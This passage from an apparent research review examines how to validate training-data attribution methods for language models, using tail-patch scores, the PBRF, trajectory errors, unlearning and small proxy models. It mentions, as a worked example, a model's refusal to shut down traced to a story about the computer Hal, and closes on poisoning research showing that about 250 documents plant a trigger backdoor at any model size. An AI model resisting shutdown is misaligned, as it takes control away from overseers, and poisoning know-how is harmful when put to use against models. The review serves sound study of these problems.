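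Low recall is not evidence that a method has found influential text either. TRAK had an MRR of 0.001, and training the model on its top-ranked sentences slightly lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, so its ranking was poor on both measures. Among the gradient methods that Chang and colleagues compared, changes that improved MRR mostly improved the effect on the model too. A very low MRR is therefore a useful warning about a gradient method, but a high MRR for BM25 is not evidence of influence, because BM25 doesn't use the model.

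Yu and colleagues defend fact tracing by arguing that retraining results are noisy and that the invented documents in their benchmark are the only possible source of the facts. The second point is true of all 50 documents about a function taken together. But as with the forty copies of the page about the moon, any one of the 50 may have no measurable effect, and a perfect score still requires a method to rank all 50 at the top.

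Distractors may well raise the probability of the right answer, because each one trains the model to produce a particular value after the words "The output of", and the query asks for the same value after the same words. If a distractor does raise that probability, a method that ranks it highly is correct but gets a lower score for doing so.

Comparing models trained with and without distractors doesn't settle this, because it measures only the combined effect of all the distractors. Each function's distractors were mixed with those of 49 other functions, which teach other values for the same template. With five or more documents per function, the models trained without distractors answered every question correctly, while average accuracy with distractors ranged from 78% to 99%. A better test would leave out the distractors for a random half of the functions and compare the probability of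 the right answer in the two halves. Fine-tuning runs of this size are short enough for an academic group to repeat with many seeds.

### From a thousand steps to pretraining

All the controlled benchmarks add their facts to a model that has finished its original pretraining. The sources are therefore known, but the resulting models differ from pretrained ones in ways that affect the scores.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments with 50 facts, the largest training set had 5,000 documents and about 627,000 tokens, and the methods ranked only these documents. The methods used gradients for about 130 million added parameters, while the original parameters stayed fixed. The short, repeated training also damaged the model, cutting its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on the functions and to 19.7% with distractors. Success on such a model shows that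 a method can find the cause of a large, recent change, which is easier than finding the cause of one small change among the hundreds of thousands of steps in a pretraining run.

The log-odds repair may carry over least. It restores gradients that shrink when the model is almost certain of a token, which happens when a model memorises a small corpus. TRAK's factor of one minus average confidence was below 0.01 for the invented documents, but Chang and colleagues measured 0.6 to 1.0 for the encyclopedia sentences they ranked with their pretrained model, and found that including the factor made little difference. Of the several losses they tried for the gradients, the ordinary loss did best.

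That is the opposite of Yu and colleagues' result, but the two experiments differed. TRAK computes gradients of the log-odds. Chang and colleagues converted these back with a correction for the whole document, while Yu and colleagues used the log-odds for each token and did not convert them back. A pretrained model can also be nearly certain of particular tokens even when its average confidence is low. For the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 passages mentioning both names, Chang and colleagues found that fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact. They suggest that the model had learned these facts early and that their gradients had faded by the end of training.

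Bordt and Pawelczyk's published model was pretrained on text with planted paraphrases about invented entities, so it can be used to compare the two losses under pretraining conditions. There are far more candidate documents than in any fine-tuning benchmark, and the model was trained on each paraphrase among ordinary web text instead of on repeated passes through a small collection. Word search can easily find the invented names, so questions that describe an entity without naming it would be a harder test.

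## Tests on the finished model that avoid retraining

Fact tracing compares a method's ranking with a list of sources, but a document can be on that list and have no effect on the model. With only the finished model, an experimenter can test for an effect directly by training the model a little further on a high-ranked document. The experimenter can also use the model's current parameters to compute the quantity that attribution scores approximate, then compare the scores with it.

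### The tail-patch score

Chang and colleagues call one extra training step on a single document a tail-patch step. The tail-patch score is the average gain from such steps:

1. Load the last checkpoint and record the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
2. Take one training step on one high-ranked document, with the same settings as in pretraining.
3. Record the probability again and subtract the old value.
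4. Go back to the original checkpoint and repeat for the rest of the method's top ten documents.
5. Average the ten gains, then average over all queries.

If θ stands for the finished model and θᵢ for the model after a step on the i-th document, the score for a query q is

tail-patch score = (1/k) Σ [p(q, θᵢ) − p(q, θ)], over the top k documents

where k is usually 10. A score of 0.90% means that the probability of the answer rose by 0.9 percentage points, for example from 20% to 20.9%.

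Chang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on 5,415 facts, which takes 54,150 steps for each method. By the rule of thumb used for the earlier estimates, that many steps on C4 passages of average length would take less than one GPU-hour, plus the time to restore the checkpoint after each step. Training the model once takes about 10,700 GPU-hours.

The table gives the average gains when the methods ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and when they ranked the 365 million C4 passages the model had trained on.

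| How the documents were chosen | Wikipedia sentences | C4 passages |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.90% | +2.11% |
| Gradient cosine | +0.71% | +1.95% |
| Annotated as stating the fact | +0.52% | no annotations |
| BM25 | +0.41% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | +0.31% | +0.54% |

TrackStar's documents raised the probability more than twice as much as BM25's in both collections, although BM25 was better at finding documents that state the facts. TrackStar's documents also raised the probability more when Chang and colleagues reworded the questions in two other ways.

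They also report averages for the top one, three and five sentences, which can be used to work out how the gain changes with rank. For TrackStar, the gain was 1.90% for the top Wikipedia sentence, and averaged about 1.15% for the next two, 0.85% for the two after that and 0.62% for the last five. The order within the top ten is therefore informative, which a removal test can't show because it deletes the whole set at once.

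Without scaling the gradients to equal length, the gain on C4 was only 0.04%, because the ranking filled up with long, irrelevant passages. Chang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that scaling helps, since a tail-patch step doesn't penalize documents that change the model a lot in general. They think scaling removes noise. Another possible reason is that their optimizer, Adafactor, usually caps the size of an update, so a document with a huge gradient doesn't produce a proportionally large step.

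Gradient methods have a built-in advantage on this test. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η on document m,

change in the query's loss ≈ −η · ∇L(q)ᵀ · ∇L(m)

which is TracIn's score at the final checkpoint with the sign reversed. A gradient method thus comes close to predicting the tail-patch score by construction, whereas BM25 doesn't use the model at all. TrackStar's lead is good evidence that its many approximations survive at the scale of 160 billion tokens. It is weaker evidence that TrackStar found the text from which the model learned the facts.

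### What a step at the end leaves out

A tail-patch step measures what a document would add to the model now, which can differ greatly from what the document contributed during training. Chang and colleagues trained the model on C4, so it had probably never seen many of the Wikipedia sentences. Steps on those sentences still raised the probability of the answers, although any sentence the model had never seen contributed nothing during training.

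The two quantities can also differ because of when a text appeared in training. In the Hubble experiments, the finished model retained little of the text planted in the first quarter of training and much more of the text planted in the last quarter. A tail-patch step gives the same gain for a text no matter when it first appeared in training.

The score is also low for facts that the model already knows well. TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.69% for facts the model got right and 1.42% for facts it got wrong, while annotated sources raised it by 0.32% and 1.10%. A model that already gives an answer a probability of 99% can gain at most one percentage point, so the documents that taught it the fact will all have tail-patch scores near zero. For the 29% of facts in the sample that the model got wrong, the score describes which documents would teach the model an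 answer it had not learned.

The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because a tail-patch step trains on a single passage. Chang and colleagues pretrained with batches of 1,024 sequences, so a passage had at most about a thousandth of the weight in its batch.

A developer who wants to repair a model may not need to know what in its training caused a mistake. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa and colleagues (2023) corrected wrong predictions in language and vision models by fine-tuning on influential examples for only a few steps. They argue that influence functions remain useful for this purpose even though some of their assumptions fail. An investigator asking why the model made the mistake would still need evidence about the original training run.

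### Comparing tail-patch scores with retraining

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that requires retraining and so cannot be made on a large model. They trained two small GPT-2-style models, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books. Their attribution method, DABGO, takes a text that the model has generated and trains the model for ten steps to make that text more likely. Separately, it trains the original model for ten steps to make the text less likely. It then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two resulting models, with the largest difference first.

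They changed the tail-patch score by taking one training step on all the top passages together and measuring the relative change, ignoring sign, in the probability of the whole generated text. The table gives this score in percent, averaged over the queries.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
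| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

The scores are large because small changes in each token's probability multiply over a long text. If a step raises the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.004, the probability of the whole text rises by 49%. This is probably why even random passages scored above 40% on the Gutenberg model. The score also ignores the sign of the change, so a passage that makes the text less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely, though a fall cannot exceed 100%.

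TrackStar did little better than random passages here, although it beat every other method in the tests its developers ran. Berdoz and colleagues ran it without the correction for features common to all the queries, and they used whole generated passages as queries instead of one-word answers. DABGO is well suited to the tail-patch score. It measures how training on the query changes the loss on a passage, while the tail-patch score measures how training on the passage changes the probability of the query. For small steps, both depend on nearly the same product of gradients.

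For four queries on the Gutenberg model, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages chosen by each method (0.1% to 0.6% of the training data) and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the generated text was consistently higher after removing DABGO's passages than after removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. They conclude that the tail-patch score is a meaningful substitute for retraining.

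That conclusion is too strong for so small a test. If the four methods were equally good, each would rank first at a given deletion size a quarter of the time. A given method would rank first at all three sizes one time in 64 if the results were independent, and one time in four if they always agreed. The actual probability is somewhere in between, because the three tests share queries and the top 20 passages are also in the top 50. The paper reports no repeat runs with different seeds and no removal of random passages, and it is inconsistent about whether there were four or five queries.

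Overlapping passages add another difficulty. The corpus was cut into passages of 256 tokens that start every 128 tokens, so nearly all the text appears in two passages. Deleting one passage leaves its text in the neighbouring passages unless the method picked those as well. A method that tends to pick neighbouring passages therefore removes more text for the same number of deletions, whether or not its ranking is better.

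Even a clear win for DABGO would only partly support the tail-patch score. Validating the score requires showing, over many sets of passages, that passages with higher tail-patch scores have larger effects when removed. The evidence here is only that one method led on both measures.

A larger test would have been affordable. By the rule of thumb, a model of 120 million parameters needs about seven seconds of GPU time for one pass over this corpus, so even a run of 100 passes would take 12 minutes. Testing fifty queries with five seeds and five ways of choosing 50 passages, one of them random, would take 1,250 runs, or about 250 GPU-hours and $500. That would answer the question for models of this size, but the result might not hold for models trained on C4, which has 80,000 times as many tokens.

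### The proximal Bregman response function

Influence functions extrapolate from the finished model, so comparing them with retraining mixes errors in the calculation with differences between the two quantities. In 2022, Bae and colleagues described a quantity that influence functions do approximate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute the PBRF for removing a document m, the experimenter starts from the finished parameters θˢ and finds the parameters θ that minimise

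(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/N) · L(m, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where N is the number of training documents. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on document m. The last term, whose strength λ is called the damping, keeps the parameters close to where they were. The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to its present ones. It uses the Bregman divergence

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ · (y − yˢ)

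where y and yˢ are the model's outputs on a document before the loss turns them into a single number, with the new and the old parameters. For a language model, this amounts to replacing the real next word with the finished model's own prediction. If the model gives "Paris" 70% and "Lyon" 30%, the first term penalises any move away from 70 and 30, even if the next word in the corpus is "Paris". The finished model is then already at the minimum before the middle term comes in, however early its training stopped.

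The least-squares example with the data 2, 4 and 9 shows the difference. Suppose training had stopped with the fit at 6, before it reached the mean of 5. Removing the 9 and training to the end would give 3, a shift of −3, but one unit of that shift comes from finishing training. Without damping, the PBRF gives 4.5, a shift of −1.5. The influence function predicts −1, which is two-thirds of the PBRF's shift because there are only three data points. With a million data points, the two would agree almost exactly, but both would still differ from full retraining.

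Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the original initial parameters, while influence functions describe a change near the finished ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the parameters from moving as far as they otherwise would |
| Non-convergence gap | Retraining to the end also continues to learn from all the other documents |
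| Linearization error | The formula extends a straight line from the rate of change at the start |
| Solver error | The computation only approximates the inverse of the Hessian |

The PBRF includes the damping and removes the gaps that come from the starting point and unfinished training, so it differs from the influence function only by linearization and solver error. In every kind of neural network that Bae and colleagues tried, the gaps from starting point, damping and unfinished training were larger than these two errors, and in most networks they were at least ten times as large. Unfinished training caused the largest gap in a small transformer trained on newspaper text for ten epochs, which is the relevant case for pretraining because pretraining also stops before convergence.

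They then removed random training images one at a time from a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits dataset and correlated the predicted change in test loss with three measured changes. The table gives the Pearson and Spearman correlations for each network.

| Prediction compared with | Correlation | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the original initial parameters | Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
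| Retraining from the original initial parameters | Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Further training from the finished model | Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Further training from the finished model | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF | Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Their experiments removed 20 images per network, and two unrelated lists of 20 numbers often have a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4. The correlations with retraining and with further training could therefore be due to chance. They probably partly reflect retraining noise, which a single run per image can't average out. The agreement with the PBRF is far too strong to be chance, but LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 suggests that a few images with large effects account for much of its Pearson correlation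 of 0.93.

Bae and colleagues suggest replacing leave-one-out retraining with the PBRF as the gold standard for influence functions. They argue that the effect of training for longer gets in the way of measuring what one document did, and that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need the exact result of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual formula for neural networks as the exact influence function of the PBRF, rather than an approximation to the classical one.

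A high correlation with the PBRF can be misleading if the damping is strong. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduces both linearization and solver error but widens the proximity gap. With extreme damping, the parameters hardly move, and both the PBRF and the influence function rank documents by the plain product of their gradients. The two rankings would then agree perfectly but have little to do with the effect of removing a document. An experimenter should report the damping along with the correlation.

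Agreement on single documents also doesn't extend to large groups. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the linearization error rose sharply. The PBRF also isn't especially quick to compute, because it requires a separate optimisation for each document. Bae and colleagues ran each optimisation for half as many epochs as the original training. At that rate, computing the PBRF of one document for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on C4 would cost about $10,500, although the result could be used for any number of queries. A check on a large model would have to use far fewer steps and a sample of the corpus.

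### Checking EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF as the target for their influence functions on language models. They replaced the Hessian in the influence formula with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and left the rest of the formula unchanged. The Gauss-Newton Hessian comes from approximating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. With damping, it always has an inverse, even if training stopped early.

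The older algorithm for applying this inverse, LiSSA, is iterative and can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. EK-FAC avoids the iteration by assuming that different layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the size of the resulting matrix along each of its main directions. Neither assumption is exactly true, so Grosse and colleagues compared both algorithms with the PBRF. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster at computing the product with the inverse.

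This result justifies using EK-FAC instead of LiSSA, but it doesn't show that either is close to the exact inverse. LiSSA is also an approximation when it stops early. Wang and colleagues got a higher LDS by iterating from the EK-FAC result, which suggests that EK-FAC could also be improved.

Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they care about. They expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of what the model has learned. For example, the induction heads in the Pythia models form during one stretch of training. A PBRF computed after that stretch starts from a model that already has them, and its first term penalises changes to the predictions they produce.

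For the story of the ship's computer Hal, a perfect match with the PBRF would mean that the influence score correctly predicts the effect of a small adjustment to the finished 52-billion-parameter model. The adjustment would make the model slightly worse at predicting the story while changing its predictions on other text as little as possible. If this made the refusal to shut down less likely, the story and the refusal would have to depend on some of the same parameters. But the model might still have learned to refuse without reading the story.

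### Errors in methods that follow the training path

SOURCE, TracIn and similar methods use checkpoints or records from the training run, so the natural thing for them to estimate is the effect of a change to that run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measure these methods' errors against trajectory-specific leave-one-out. The experimenter leaves document m out of the update at one step t, then repeats every later step with the same batches and settings. The resulting change in the query's final loss is the true value. Because everything else stays the same, there is almost no retraining noise.

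The standard formula for predicting this difference assumes plain gradient descent:

predicted change ≈ ηₜ · ∇L(q)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ··· (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) · ∇L(m)

Here T is the number of steps, and η and H are the learning rate and the Hessian at each step. Leaving out the document changes the parameters slightly at step t, and each factor in brackets describes how a later training step alters that change. Multiplying the final parameter change by the query gradient gives the change in loss.

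Deng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in this calculation. A formula may describe a different training procedure from the one the developers used. It may describe the right procedure but treat each step as linear. Rounding and other hardware irregularities also make even an exact repeat of the run differ slightly, though Deng and colleagues found this to be a small part of the total error.

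The most damaging mismatch was the optimizer. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that follows AdamW and compared both versions with the true values. The table shows Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

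| Model and training | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining on WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

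Using the right optimizer helped in every case, and on the language models it raised the correlation by 74% to 102%. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the document and the end of training, because each step adds more error. For documents in the last few steps, the ranking within a batch was nearly perfect on the digit classifiers at every learning rate.

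Both factors are unfavourable in pretraining. Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 187,000 steps, so a method that follows training from a document in the first batch has to go through nearly all of them. SOURCE replaces the steps with a few segments, which saves compute but adds a different kind of approximation. Deng and colleagues didn't test models with more than a billion parameters, and their language models were already pretrained at the start.

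They also derived an estimate of the error for each document that needs no retraining, only a record of the original run and one extra calculation per step. On the digit classifiers, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error in the predicted parameters. If this held for language models, an investigator could at least tell which scores to distrust.

A developer who kept a late checkpoint could also check some scores directly. Repeating the last 1,000 of the 187,000 steps would cost about $110 for the 8-billion-parameter model at the earlier price, so 100 repeats, each leaving out a different document from the start of that stretch, would cost $11,000. The developer would first have to repeat the stretch with nothing removed, to see whether hardware irregularities alone cause differences as large as the effect of one document. Good results would be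 weak evidence that scores are accurate for early documents, which have the largest errors.

### Unlearning a document

Unlearning methods adjust a finished model to remove the effect of particular training data. Another test is therefore to unlearn the documents that an attribution method ranks highest and see whether the behaviour disappears. The usual method is gradient ascent, which takes training steps that raise the loss on those documents, often with a penalty for changing parameters that matter for other text.

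Researchers have more often done the reverse. According to Berdoz and colleagues, earlier methods make the model unlearn the query and then look for the training data whose loss rises most. This assumes that a document's influence on the query is similar to the query's influence on the document. In Berdoz and colleagues' comparison, the top three Wikipedia passages had a tail-patch score of 83.4% with ascent alone, 22.5% with descent alone and 101.2% with both. This score measures how well unlearning predicts the effect of an extra training step, which is a weaker test than retraining.

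A behaviour's disappearance after unlearning can be misleading. Gradient ascent on the Hal story changes parameters that the model may use for any story in which a machine begs for its life, so the refusal could weaken even if the model learned it from other stories. Too much ascent can damage the model so broadly that many behaviours disappear together. Gradient ascent can also make the model avoid certain words while leaving the underlying tendency in place, so the behaviour may return when the prompt is reworded or after a little more ordinary training.

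An experimenter can look for these problems by unlearning comparable documents that should be irrelevant, testing reworded prompts and briefly resuming training on text that doesn't contain the behaviour. Planted documents allow a sharper check, because the withheld ones show how the model treats text it wasn't trained on. In the invented-people example, the log-probability of the right birthplace was −1.5 for biographies that appeared 64 times and −7.0 for their withheld partners. Successful unlearning should lower the −1.5 to about −7. If it falls to −12, the model gives the right town a far lower probability than it would if it had never been trained on the biography, so gradient ascent has trained it to avoid the answer.

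## Whether small and large models respond alike to changes in data

Most retraining tests are affordable only on small models. Applying their results to a large model means assuming that adding or removing the same documents would change both models in much the same way. Researchers call the small model a proxy and the large one the reference model. They can check the assumption whenever they can afford to train both.

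### Losses across whole corpora

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) is the most direct test of whether small and large language models respond alike to changes in data. Its reference model has 760 million parameters, the most the available compute allowed, and its smallest proxy has 40 million. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed compute budget. Smaller models therefore trained on less text, and training compute fell with the square of model size. The smallest proxy is 19 times smaller than the reference model and used about 370 times less compute.

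They trained models on ten corpora. Six came from ordinary sources: a mixture of web and other text, scientific preprints, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and Markdown files. The other four were selections from C4. One held the passages that an attribution method predicted would help most on certain tasks, one held those it predicted would hurt most, and two held passages chosen to resemble the tasks. The test sets were C4, a second general collection called the Pile, and four benchmarks. For each test set q, they computed

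r(q) = correlation between the small and the large model's loss on q, over the ten training corpora

If r is close to 1, a corpus that raises the small model's loss also raises the large model's loss, roughly in proportion.

The correlation was high on four of the six test sets, even for the smallest proxy. It was lower on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and on TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions. The 40-million-parameter proxy tracked the reference model poorly on both. A proxy with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute, tracked it well on most test sets. (The appendix instead gives 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute for the proxy in the same plot.) On single questions, the two models' losses agreed for the great majority of those in HellaSwag, which tests choosing the likeliest ending to a short text, but for fewer of those in SQuAD.

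Ten corpora are few points for estimating a correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.9 and the losses are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98. The corpora also differ from one another far more than a corpus differs from a copy with a few documents removed. Suppose nine corpora give similar losses, while the tenth, made of code, raises both models' loss by 1. If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each model and is unrelated between them, the expected correlation is still about 0.9, although the small model's losses do not help predict how the large model's losses order the other nine corpora.

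High correlations between small and large models across whole sources are good evidence that small models can identify a very unsuitable corpus. They are much weaker evidence that small models can distinguish between two similar corpora, and weaker still that they can predict the effect of single documents.

*DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, and measured how accurately the small models predict which corpora are better for the largest one. The accuracy depended on the benchmark. Results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the ARC science questions took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag. Results on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict at every size.

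HellaSwag was one of the easy cases for Khaddaj and colleagues, so the two results seem to conflict, but they may come from testing different things. A small model's loss can track a large model's across very different corpora without reliably showing which of two good corpora is better for the large model.

### Abilities the small model lacks

A proxy can be informative about a task it can't do. Khaddaj and colleagues found that some proxies were no more accurate than random guessing on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but their losses correlated strongly with the reference model's.

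A change in the data can affect a small model's loss without changing its accuracy, because accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right answer first. For example, if a model gives the right ending a probability of 10% after training on one corpus and 20% after training on another, and gives a wrong ending 40% both times, its accuracy on that question is zero in both cases, but its loss falls from 2.3 to 1.6. An experimenter who measures only accuracy on a small model could wrongly conclude that the change in the data had no effect.

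Some abilities appear only in models above a certain size, at least when measured by accuracy. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran their ten simultaneous experiments on models of 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with the same changes to the data each time, including the synthetic school arithmetic. The smallest model didn't learn to solve the arithmetic problems, but the other three did. A removal test on the smallest model would show that the half a million problems contributed nothing to its accuracy, and it would be wrong to apply that result to the larger models.

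Other insertions affected models of every size. The 179-million-parameter model answered some questions about the invented entities, though less accurately than the larger models, and the poisoned texts worked on it too.

Matlin and colleagues warn that accuracy near chance limits attribution. Khaddaj and colleagues' results suggest that using loss instead partly removes this limit, but their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and may not hold for multi-step reasoning. An experimenter could test this by training the 179-million-parameter model with and without the arithmetic problems and comparing the two versions' loss on correct worked solutions.

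### Removing the same text at several sizes

The detoxification experiments by Coalson and colleagues include a direct comparison of model sizes that doesn't use influence functions. As baselines for their own method, they replaced documents that contained banned words, or that an automatic classifier judged toxic, with clean text. Neither filter depends on the model being trained, so they made the same kind of change to the same billion-token corpus for all four models. Toxicity is measured as the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts, and the reductions in this table are calculated from the published scores.

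| Model | Toxicity with no filter | Reduction from the word filter | Reduction from the classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.557 | 26% | 39% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.571 | 23% | 38% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.585 | 22% | 36% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.584 | 25% | 36% |

The reductions are similar enough that running the classifier filter only on the smallest model would have predicted its effect on the larger ones to within about three percentage points. Within the Pythia family, the reductions shrink a little as the models grow, but the experiment covers too narrow a range of sizes to show whether this continues.

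The side effects varied much more with model size. Coalson and colleagues' own method, which penalises a model for predicting selected tokens, raised perplexity on ordinary text by 4% in the 160-million-parameter model, 5% in the next, 19% in the larger Pythia model and 29% in the Llama model. They attribute the larger increases in larger models to the small corpus. Each model also had its own selection of tokens in this comparison, so some of the difference could come from the choice of tokens. A test that measured only toxicity would have missed the difference in side effects, because the effect on toxicity was similar across sizes.

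Khaddaj and colleagues compared small and large image classifiers. For each of four CIFAR-10 test images, they removed up to 10% of the training images, chosen at random, from those with the highest or lowest attribution scores, or from those most or least similar to the test image. In other runs they removed 25% to 75% of the images in the test image's class. On each reduced dataset they trained eight small networks and eight large ones, which had about 64 times as many parameters. Plotted against each other, the average margins of the small and large networks fell along a line.

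This is closer to a removal test than the comparison across the ten corpora, because each dataset lacks a particular set of examples. But it covers only four test images, and the datasets that lacked most of a class probably account for much of the spread along the line.

### Choosing data with a proxy

If small and large models respond alike to changes in data, an experimenter could compute attribution scores on a small model and use them for a large one. Khaddaj and colleagues trained image classifiers of many widths, computed TRAK scores on each, and measured the LDS of each set of scores against retrained copies of the widest network.

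On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, scores from the widest network itself had an LDS of 0.21. Scores from the worst proxy had an LDS of 0.19, even though the paper reports that the smallest proxies were 1,000 times smaller than the widest network. The parameter counts it lists, 242,000 and 181 million, give a ratio of about 750. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller.

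Retraining noise affects every proxy's LDS equally, so the loss of a tenth is a fair comparison. But the large network's own scores have an LDS of only 0.21, so they predict little of how its outputs vary, and a proxy has little accuracy to lose. Khaddaj and colleagues say that better attribution methods could change the trade-off between size and quality. MAGIC, for instance, came close to a perfect score by following one training run step by step, and a proxy can't supply those details because it isn't part of that run.

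The networks were also unusually comparable, because Khaddaj and colleagues used μP, a technique that sets up networks of different widths so that the same training settings work well for all of them. Language models from different developers or generations differ in much more than width, and nobody has repeated this LDS experiment on a language model's pretraining.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well smaller language models select training data for a larger one. They scored a pool of 160 billion tokens with proxies of 125 million, 350 million and 760 million parameters, then trained the 760-million-parameter reference model on the passages predicted to help most with SQuAD or with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Selections made with any of the three proxies gave much better results than a random selection of the same size. The gain held up as the proxy's training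 compute fell to about a quarter of the reference model's. That limit rests on a single intermediate model, because the next proxy down used 34 times less compute.

The saving is also smaller than the training figures suggest, because most of the compute goes into scoring the pool. The GPU-hours here are calculated from Khaddaj and colleagues' operation counts and the hardware assumed in the earlier estimates. They cover one trained model and its scores, but the experiment averaged scores over three models.

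| Model used for scoring | Training compute, relative to 760 million parameters | Total compute, relative to 760 million parameters | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.16 | 300 |
| 350 million | 0.23 | 0.46 | 850 |
| 760 million | 1 | 1 | 1,900 |
| 8 billion | 113 | 13 | 24,500 |

A proxy with a quarter of the training compute therefore saved only about half of the total. Using a 125-million-parameter proxy in place of an 8-billion-parameter model would cut the cost by a factor of 82, saving about $48,000 for each set of scores, but Khaddaj and colleagues did not test whether data selected with such a small proxy would suit a model that large.

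Coalson and colleagues used each of their four models to select toxic tokens, then trained the others with penalties on those tokens. The resulting toxicity differed by at most 0.044 from that of models trained on their own selections. This difference is small next to the total reduction of about 0.45, but it is a third or more of the 0.10 to 0.14 that remained. Larger proxies were not consistently better, and the smallest often did about as well as the largest. They also used a 1-billion-parameter proxy to choose tokens for fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that had been pretrained on a different corpus. The method worked at least as well on this model as on the smaller ones.

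This is good evidence that the same tokens affect models of these sizes in a similar way. But the models shared the corpus and the positions of the penalised tokens, so the test doesn't answer Matlin and colleagues' question about new text. Toxic language is also an easy case because its words are recognisable without any model, which is why the classifier filter worked at every size. The result might be different for a behaviour whose sources don't resemble it.

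### How many documents a larger model needs

Bordt and Pawelczyk planted the same few copies of benchmark questions and their answers in the training data of four models of different sizes. The gain in accuracy from having seen the answers increased with model size.

In practice, developers also train larger models on more text, which weakens the effect of a fixed number of copies, as happened with the Hubble models. If model and corpus grow together, the two tendencies could cancel out, or either could outweigh the other.

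For one kind of document, the effects of a larger model and a larger corpus seem to cancel. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, inserted documents that teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach the behavior at every size, but 100 were not, so an attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents rather than a constant share of the corpus.

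Scaling an experiment down can therefore give the wrong answer if the investigator keeps the share of poisoned documents constant. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether 250 suspicious documents could have given a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor, and trains a 600-million-parameter proxy on a twentieth of the text. At a constant share, the proxy's corpus would contain only about 12 of the documents, far too few to create a backdoor, so the documents would wrongly appear harmless. Keeping all 250 would give the right answer.

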